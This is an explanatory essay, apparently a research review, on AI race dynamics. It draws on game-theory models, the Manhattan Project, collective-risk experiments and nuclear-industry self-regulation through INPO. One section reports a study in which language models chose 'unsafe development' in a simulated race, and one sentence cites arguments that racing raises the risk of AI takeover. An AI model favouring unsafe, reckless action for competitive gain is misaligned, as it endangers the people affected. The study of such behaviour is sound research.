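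Openness also helped in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond when a rival speeds up. Real developers can respond too, unlike the teams in the 2013 model, which choose their level of safety only once. This is a reason to prefer openness among developers, at least if they are trying to cooperate.

### A loss that nobody avoids by waiting

In the first three rows of the table above, a worse disaster made teams more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a revision of the December 2025 paper *The Suicide Region*, argues that in some races the size of the disaster makes no difference.

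Tan imagines two players who could each deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first or let the other do so. If the system is safe, whoever deploys first takes the prize. If it is not, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 0, and there is a 30% chance of disaster whoever deploys. In a disaster, each player loses *X*. Deploying is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3*X*, or 70 − 0.3*X*, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth −0.3*X*. The expected loss from disaster is the same either way, so deploying is better by 70 however large *X* is.

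The "suicide region" covers the cases where a player deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. In this example, the region begins when *X* passes about 233. If *X* is 1,000, deploying is worth −230 and waiting is worth −300, so the player deploys.

A worse disaster enlarges the region. A player with no rival would need a prize of at least 429 to take the risk with *X* at 1,000, or 857 with *X* at 2,000. A player sure that its rival will deploy needs a prize only large enough to cover the cost of deployment, whatever *X* is.

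Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its enemy refrains too, so both countries have more reason to wait if war would be more destructive. In Tan's race, the player who waits is just as exposed to the disaster as the player who deploys.

Tan expects a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI disaster, to do little by itself to frighten rivals into cooperating, although people often hope it would. It would only raise the players' estimate of a loss that cancels out. It would help if it led governments to change the payoffs.

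One way to change them is to require whoever deploys first to post a large deposit, which they forfeit if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Only the deployer would bear this loss, so it would not cancel out. The deposit would have to be twice what a disaster would cost each player to bring private decisions into line with the common good. Tan concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage recklessness. The other remedy is to share the prize. If deployment costs 7 in the example above and *X* is 1,000, the player who comes second would have to receive about 49% of the prize.

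### Why the models disagree

The loss cancels only if waiting doesn't change the chance of disaster. Suppose instead that a player who waits reduces the chance from 30% to 20%. Waiting is then worth −0.2*X*, and is the better choice once *X* exceeds 700. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny difference in risk outweighs the prize.

The table shows how much better deploying is than waiting under several assumptions. A negative number means that waiting is better.

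| Assumption | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of disaster whoever deploys | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Waiting cuts the chance to 20% | 60 | −30 | −930 |
| 30% chance whoever deploys, but a 10% chance that the rival would wait too | 67 | 40 | −230 |
| 30% chance whoever deploys, and second place gets 40% of the prize | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| The rival's system has a 40% chance of disaster | 80 | 170 | 1,070 |

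Tan's main result assumes the first row, whereas models of cooperation assume something closer to the second or third. One player's caution could lower the total risk if each project carried its own danger, or if the player who waited did safety research that its rival would use. Tan's model leaves out both possibilities. Safety improves with time in the model, but the player who waits gains nothing from this because waiting doesn't delay the rival's deployment.

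Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes a position between the two. Each of three AI companies adds a third of the total danger, so a company that slows down makes everyone safer. But it considers only the harm to itself, and its rivals only partly match its slowdown. One company's restraint therefore achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

Shared responsibility for safety can also make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the danger grows as the eventual loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's. Both states then benefit from safety, but each would like the other to provide it.

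#### Is the race already under way?

The third row of the table shows that the better choice depends heavily on the rival's intentions. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival would wait too, waiting is better once the loss exceeds about 2,300.

Tan says that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues describes the time before a race, when countries can still choose whether to start one, while his own describes a race already in progress. The payoffs support this. In the RAND model too, a country has no reason to hold back alone, however large the shared cost, because the cost affects its choice only if the rival is holding back.

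Both models imply the same response to a rival who is certain to race, but they differ on whether that certainty is justified. Frontier developers were clearly racing in late 2026, which favours Tan. But they release new AI models every few months and can watch one another and change course between releases, whereas Tan's players make one irreversible choice. His result therefore seems to fit a final decision about an overwhelmingly powerful system better than the years leading up to it.

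Tan thinks that reliable monitoring could calm the early part of a race by showing the leader that its rival is far from finishing. Near the end, he expects the opposite, because a laggard that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

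#### Does the winner take everything?

Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing. If second place gets 40% of the prize, as in the fourth row of the table, the advantage of deploying falls from 70 to 14, and an equal split would remove it.

But a race can be very dangerous even if the winner gets much less than the whole prize. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A company that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize. If speed had no effect on who won, the same companies would take 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%.

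Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from someone else's scenario, then set the strength of the competition so that racing would produce that speed, so these figures do not predict what real companies will do. They do help separate two reasons for haste, which are competing for the prize and ignoring part of the danger. If each company counted all the danger from its own work but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. If it ignored two thirds of the danger but did not compete, the risk would be 12%. Either change alone reduces the risk a great deal, but it takes both to bring it down to 6%.

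### "It would be safer in our hands"

In the last row of the table on deploying and waiting, a developer thinks its rival's system is more likely than its own to cause a disaster. Waiting then raises the danger, so a larger loss gives the developer more reason to go first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", which equals the loss multiplied by the difference in risk. With a loss of 1,000 and a difference of ten percentage points, the premium is 100, compared with 70 from the prize, and it would lead the developer to race even if it cared nothing for the prize.

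Fear of the disaster leads most directly to a race when developers would like to stop but believe that if they don't build AI, others will, and that would be worse. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives this popular version of the argument. Tan finds the same belief in statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy rivals.

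A developer may be right to believe that the world is safer if it deploys first, provided it is more careful than its rival and the rival is certain to deploy otherwise. But several developers cannot each be the safest, and each has good reason to overrate its own safety. If two rivals each think the other's system is ten percentage points riskier, at least one is wrong, yet both will hurry more the worse they expect a disaster to be. Tan therefore expects a warning shot to speed up a race between rivals who think this way.

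The argument also depends on the rival going ahead, as in Katzke and Futerman's example of the United States and China. A developer might put the risk of catastrophe at 30% from its own system and 40% from its rival's. If it ignores the prize for winning, it should wait when it thinks the rival is less than 75% likely to deploy. A developer who talks as if the rival's success were inevitable ignores the most important choice, which is whether the rival deploys at all.

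Racing may also remove the safety advantage that justified it. Suppose a careful developer has a 30% chance of disaster when it takes its time, but a 40% chance, the same as its rival's, when it rushes to stay ahead. The saviour premium is then zero. *Against racing to AGI* argues that an AI race raises both the risk that AI systems take over and the risk that people gradually lose control without a sudden takeover. It says the same is true if AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A developer should therefore compare its rival's system with the one it would build in a hurry.

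### The Manhattan Project

The effort to build the first atomic bomb shows how fear of a rival can start a project that continues after the fear has gone. Many of the physicists on it feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. One was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Liverpool in 1939. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explained that he had convinced himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He did not envisage the Allies using theirs, even against Germany. In the terms of the 2013 race model, his enmity was close to 1, because a successful German bomb was itself the disaster he feared.

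Some of the scientists also feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that one of them, the physicist Edward Teller, privately urged the American government to delay so that the scientists could do more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that such a fire was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government put speed first partly because it did not know how much progress the Germans had made.

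By 1943 the war was turning against Germany. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the fear of a German bomb was fading and that many of the project's scientists had begun to fear what would come after the war. Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, in January 1944. In a 1989 interview (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Nuclear Museum), he recalled that the scale of the American effort had changed his mind. If the bomb took so much money, labour and industry in the United States, he reasoned, Germany was very unlikely to build one while losing the war.

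Rotblat did not leave the Manhattan Project at once. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. A small chance of a terrible outcome kept him at work for most of a year, though he was unhappy about it.

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, because the Soviets were then allies and were losing thousands of people every day on the Eastern Front. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat he expected an arms race between East and West to follow. For Groves, at least, the Soviet Union was already replacing Germany as the rival.

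Towards the end of 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he asked to leave. The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could disprove much of it from the dates, and the chief admitted the file was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Because his reason was kept secret, any colleague at Los Alamos who shared his doubts could not learn from his departure that someone else had them too.

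*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Rotblat asked others who had joined because of Germany why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use the results. He was writing forty years later and relying on conversations, so his ranking of their motives is only an impression. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test took place in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki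 in August.

Better information might have prevented this race, although Armstrong and colleagues found otherwise for teams that really are competing. Einstein, who had signed a letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 warning of a possible German bomb, said after the war that he would have done nothing to support building the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. But Rotblat's experience suggests that the information would have had to come early. By the time he was sure that Germany would fail, the project had a large staff, an almost finished bomb and new uses for it.

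The comparison with AI companies has limits, because the Manhattan Project was a secret wartime government programme to make a weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz notes critics' objections that AI has uses throughout the economy and that private companies do much of the work, but replies that a case can provide useful warnings without being closely similar. AI companies can also buy and test their competitors' products, so they are unlikely to be racing against a project that no longer exists. They could more easily repeat what happened later in the Manhattan Project, when the original reason for hurrying disappeared and people found other reasons to carry on. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

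## How do people behave in experiments when disaster is possible?

The formal models assume that each player works out their best choice and expects rivals to do the same. Researchers have also run such games with real people, playing for modest sums of money, to see whether the threat of a shared loss makes a group cooperate.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game that several later experiments adapt. Six players each get €40. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, it pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, there is a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of a disaster in which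 all the players lose their remaining money.

Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk of disaster was 90%, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reran that version of the game.

The failures at lower risks make sense, because players who cared only about money had no reason to contribute. Giving an equal share of the target costs €20 and leaves €20. If nobody in the group contributes, each player keeps €36 on average when the risk is 10% and €20 when it is 50%. At 90% the average drops to €4, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A player who expects the other five to give €20 each keeps €20 by doing the same, and about €4 by giving nothing. About half the groups still failed at 90%, the only risk level where the threat made cooperation clearly worthwhile.

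These players could not talk to one another. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested a minimal form of communication in groups of three, seven and eleven, and found that it helped. Companies can talk to one another, so experiments that let players exchange promises are the closer comparison.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten members. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Each student also received a separate €20, which ensured that nobody lost money overall.

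Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but none were binding. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and that a computerised spinning wheel would pick it after they had paid. Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain for half of the groups.

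| Threshold | Loss per player | Average pledge per player | Average chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but they did far worse when they were unsure where the threshold for it lay. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, only four bought more than 100 chips. This reduced their chance of disaster to between 80% and 93%, and all four then lost on the spin of the wheel.

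The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each. The tenth student's 15 chips cost €6, return €0.75 and prevent a loss of €15. If that student holds back even one chip, everyone loses the full €15, so nobody can free ride safely. Barrett concludes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases the threat of catastrophe enforces the agreement.

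If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten members together. The group should therefore buy all 200, yet each member gains by leaving the €1 chips to the others. Because the risk now falls gradually instead of disappearing at a known threshold, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

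The students also kept their promises less often when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one member in each bought far fewer. With an uncertain threshold, the average pledge was slightly higher, but about four students in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Questionnaire answers suggest that many had used their proposals to encourage others to buy chips.

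AI developers are closer to the second situation, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before it could cause mass death. By contrast, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing keep level with a safety threshold, which requires knowing where it is.

### How much uncertainty is too much?

Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed if the uncertainty was below a certain level and fail above it. They kept the same payoffs and varied the width of the range. The table shows their success rates, as reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), beside the value of one more €1 chip to its buyer.

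| Threshold | Value of the chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

A chip is worth contributing only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide, and groups stopped succeeding once the range was wider than that. Even when the range was narrower, most groups failed. A scientific estimate would have to be very precise to bring about cooperation by itself.

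People may become less uncertain about a real danger as it approaches, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a late warning could help a group avoid disaster. They used Milinski's ten-round game with 240 people from the University of Western Australia, who played in groups of six and started with $40 each. A group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range.

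Hurlstone and colleagues compared the groups by how many had raised $120. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% had, compared with 30% of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference, with 40% of groups raising $120. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, 70% did. With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 30% to 70% could be chance, although the more precise warning clearly increased what people paid in the second half of the game.

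Even then, only two of the ten groups with the precise warning raised the $132, or $22 per player, that would have ruled out disaster. The other eight gambled that the threshold was in the lower part of the range. People who have learned roughly where a danger begins may still risk getting very close to it.

*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that climate tipping points are too uncertain and too abstract to trigger action. The experiments support only part of this. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. But these contributions still fall well short of what the group needs.

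Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs instead of relying on fear. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. If a country would lose more from these restrictions than it could gain by free riding, it is better off joining as long as others join, even if nobody knows at what point disaster would begin.

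### A race between two imaginary companies

In these games, players could only choose whether to pay. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added a rival and a prize for beating it. The study recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each received £2 and could earn a bonus of up to £5. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

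Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two companies shared the points if they tied.

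Unsafe choices created a risk of a "setback", in which a player lost everything earned in the race. The risk was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, someone who played unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the setback did not affect the rival's earnings, so players had no reason to worry about the rival's safety for its own sake. The experiment therefore tests how people weigh the fear of losing a race against the fear of an accident that ruins only themselves, not how they respond to a shared disaster.

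Raising the maximum risk had little effect. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

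The lower-risk group differed significantly from the other two in a simple comparison, but not in the main regressions. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

The prize may explain why a maximum risk of 90% frightened people so little. The table shows one player's average earnings, in points, over a race of the expected length, nine rounds.

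| How the two companies play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always safe against a rival who is always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 60% or 90%, two companies that are always safe do far better than two that are always unsafe. But a company can beat a rival that makes no unsafe moves by making just one, which carries a risk of only 10% even under the harshest rule. One unsafe move therefore brings a large reward unless the rival responds to it.

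Players probably imitated their opponents, but it is uncertain how strongly. The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of what a player did next. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. One regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, among players who had just played safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after the opponent played unsafe, and the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

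The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han call all these analyses exploratory and warn that they cannot conclude from the regressions that one move caused the next.

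### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play this race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

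Some of the models responded to risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high. Gemini 3 Flash made unsafe moves 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% of the time at the highest.

A sentence in the instructions could affect how the models played more than the danger did. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks, the rate of unsafe play differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious and the boldest description, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play.

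It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models above. The race still had no shared disaster, so these results are better evidence of how the models respond to instructions than of whether fear makes rivals cooperate.

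### From students to chief executives

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, as in 19 of the 20 comparable studies that Barrett and Dannenberg list. They could lose perhaps €20, which the experimenters had given them an hour earlier, and the consequences ended with the session. A chief executive, by contrast, answers to investors, deals with the same rivals for years and may believe that a disaster would be fatal.

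Some evidence suggests that incentives matter more than the type of person. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, as in the AI race, cautious people behaved much like bold ones. Experienced negotiators have also behaved much like the students. Under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments agreed to limit global warming to 2°C, then pledged cuts that, by Barrett and Dannenberg's account, virtually guaranteed missing the target. But climate talks have many other difficulties, so this does not prove that an uncertain threshold was the cause.

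The size of the loss in the experiment is harder to apply to AI developers. With a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, a student had no selfish reason to buy an expensive chip because the loss was only €15. If the loss had been more than €95, the same chip would have been worth buying for anyone who expected the others to buy theirs, and the game would have been a stag hunt despite the uncertainty about the threshold. An executive who expects to die in a disaster has far more at stake, relative to what they would give up by being cautious. Experimenters cannot threaten anyone with such a loss, so the collapse of cooperation among students does not show that executives who are truly afraid would also fail to cooperate.

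In other respects, cooperation was easier in the experiments than it would be in the AI industry. The experimenters told every player that the danger was real, how much they would lose and what would prevent it, and in the group games each player had the same money and the same share to pay. Developers disagree about all of this. Groups often failed even though they agreed about the danger and needed to give up only a few euros. Companies that dispute the danger and would have to give up a lead are unlikely to find cooperation easier, unless they can build trust or punish defectors in ways the students could not.

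## What did fear of another accident do to the nuclear power industry?

American electricity companies have spent more than forty-five years inspecting one another's nuclear power stations and putting pressure on the worst-run ones. They began after March 1979, when the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Until then, US reactors had run for a combined 400 years or so without a major accident, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011).

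President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It called for strict government standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months later, in December 1979, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. In 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. It cited officials who remembered each company before the accident as an "island unto itself".

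The executives who founded INPO feared for their industry. They had little reason to fear for their own lives, since the accident had killed nobody. Customers had ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978, but cancelled 97 of them before they were finished (Ellis, 2015, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*). A second accident at any company's plant could have ended the business for everyone. In 2010 the chairman of one utility told reporters that the companies knew they would "sink or swim together" (Claims Journal).

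Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists this shared crisis first among the reasons INPO worked. He also credits a strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. It was easier for the utilities to start cooperating than it would be for most rivals, because they sold electricity in different regions and seldom competed for customers.

INPO's founders may have hoped to soften the coming government rules, but regulation became much stricter, and they kept INPO going anyway. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously, according to INPO's chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The commission, or NRC, is the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them.

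### How the companies police one another

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. In 2010 an inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more reviewing its findings. Inspectors also watch the plant's operators deal with simulated emergencies. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, said the process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

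Between inspections, plants must report mishaps to INPO, the most urgent within six working days. INPO passes the lessons on without naming the plant, and members must act on its most serious recommendations.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At its annual conference, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and reads out the grade of every plant. An executive whose plant has a 4 must immediately explain why. The others may offer to lend staff, since a bad plant endangers them too. At dinner, in front of everyone else at the conference, INPO names only the plants that got a 1. According to the oil spill commission, about 40% of plants received a 1 and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4.

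INPO keeps the grades from the public, arguing that workers will talk frankly about problems only if their words stay private. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of what INPO says. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can judge the industry impartially.

A bad grade from INPO is expensive as well as embarrassing. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage to plants and interruptions to their power, and it charges plants with better INPO grades less. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none had tried by 2010. Membership is legally voluntary, but a company that left could lose its insurance. This kind of penalty can get companies out of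 a prisoner's dilemma, because a careless company pays more whatever the others do.

INPO also meets the regulator, the NRC, four times a year to discuss trends, and reports any serious problems it finds at a particular plant. This gives INPO leverage over a company that ignores its peers, because the NRC issued the company's licence.

### Paying for somebody else's accident

The Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents, gives companies another reason to care about one another's plants. Owners buy ordinary liability insurance for each plant. If an accident does more damage than that insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor in the country must pay towards the rest, up to a fixed limit per reactor. An owner's safety record doesn't affect how much it pays.

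Devanney, a blogger, calls the arrangement a suicide pact and believes the companies founded INPO because they suddenly understood it after Three Mile Island. This is doubtful, because in 1979 the limit was $5 million per reactor, very little beside the cost of losing a plant. Even in 1987, the Act required only about $660 million of cover in all (Dubin and Rothwell 1987, *Preparing for the Improbable*). Congress raised the limit to $63 million per reactor the following year, and it is now more than $150 million, so the Act gives companies a stronger reason to watch each other today than it did when they founded INPO.

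But the Act also caps the total the companies owe, so they do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents. The cap does not limit their fear of losing the public's consent to run reactors at all.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for years. In December 1984 inspectors found that the plant was getting worse and told the company's two top executives. A year later the inspectors gave the plant a grade of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent letters and met the executives privately. In November 1986 the NRC's chairman also met the chief executive. By then the plant's grade had improved to 4.

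On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that operators were sleeping in the control room, and a week later it ordered the plant to shut down, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Witnesses told the company's investigators about video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

The oil spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate wrote that the NRC learned of the sleeping from engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first told the managers, without success. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after its first one. Pate's account is more credible because he was writing at the time and had no reason to play down INPO's part. By his account, a tip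 to the regulator closed the plant after more than two years of peer pressure had failed to fix it.

INPO had more influence once the reactors were off. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry, who urged the executives to accept their share of the blame, but the executives preferred to blame the operators. In September 1987 inspectors gave the plant another rating of 5. When INPO presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why he was hearing about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

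On 11 January 1988 Pate took the matter to the company's board in a letter that Austin (1988), the company's president, later forwarded to the NRC. Pate wrote that the trouble came from the top of the company, and that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced any consequences. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

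The president resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that on 7 March the company named his successor and announced that its chief executive would retire. In April 1989 the NRC voted to let the plant restart. Based on figures in the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, or roughly $10 million a month.

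Those losses probably explain why the board listened to Pate in 1988, after the executives had brushed him off in 1986. The company needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, and the NRC would be reading his letter, so ignoring him could keep the plant closed and losing money. INPO contributed a judgement from inside the industry that the bosses had to go, which the regulator might have found harder to supply.

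### Did the plants become safer?

The reactors ran better after Three Mile Island. They operated about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and above 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal. Ellis gives before-and-after numbers without labels, but they appear to show that a typical reactor went from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and that collective radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

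Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO traced many of them to a few kinds of equipment, such as transformers and the pumps and pipes that feed water to the plant. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", its name for mishaps that could lead to worse ones. In a chapter dated January 2025, it called this goal challenging. A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place said in an interview that the industry had beaten the target every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true, but the underlying data are private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how well the industry is doing.

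Emergency shutdowns are also only a rough guide to the risk of a disaster, which is what the companies fear most. Disasters are too rare to show a trend, but a simple calculation is encouraging. The United States had one major accident in its first 400 or so reactor-years. About 100 reactors have run for more than 45 years since then, and at the old rate they would have had about eleven more, but they have had none. A rate based on a single accident could easily be several times too high, but even a third of that rate would imply three or four accidents.

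It is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Three Mile Island also brought a sudden and permanent increase in government safety regulation. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats that increase as a natural experiment, but the new rules and INPO arrived at almost the same time and applied to the same plants. Every company joined INPO, so there were no American plants outside it to use for comparison. Operators were also gaining experience and would surely have learned something without either INPO or the new rules. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's influence in 1998 and concluded that it had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But any such model has to assume how the plants would have done without INPO, because nobody observed that.

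There is better evidence on the separate question of whether the pursuit of profit makes plants less safe. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of all US reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes at the others. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants generated more electricity.

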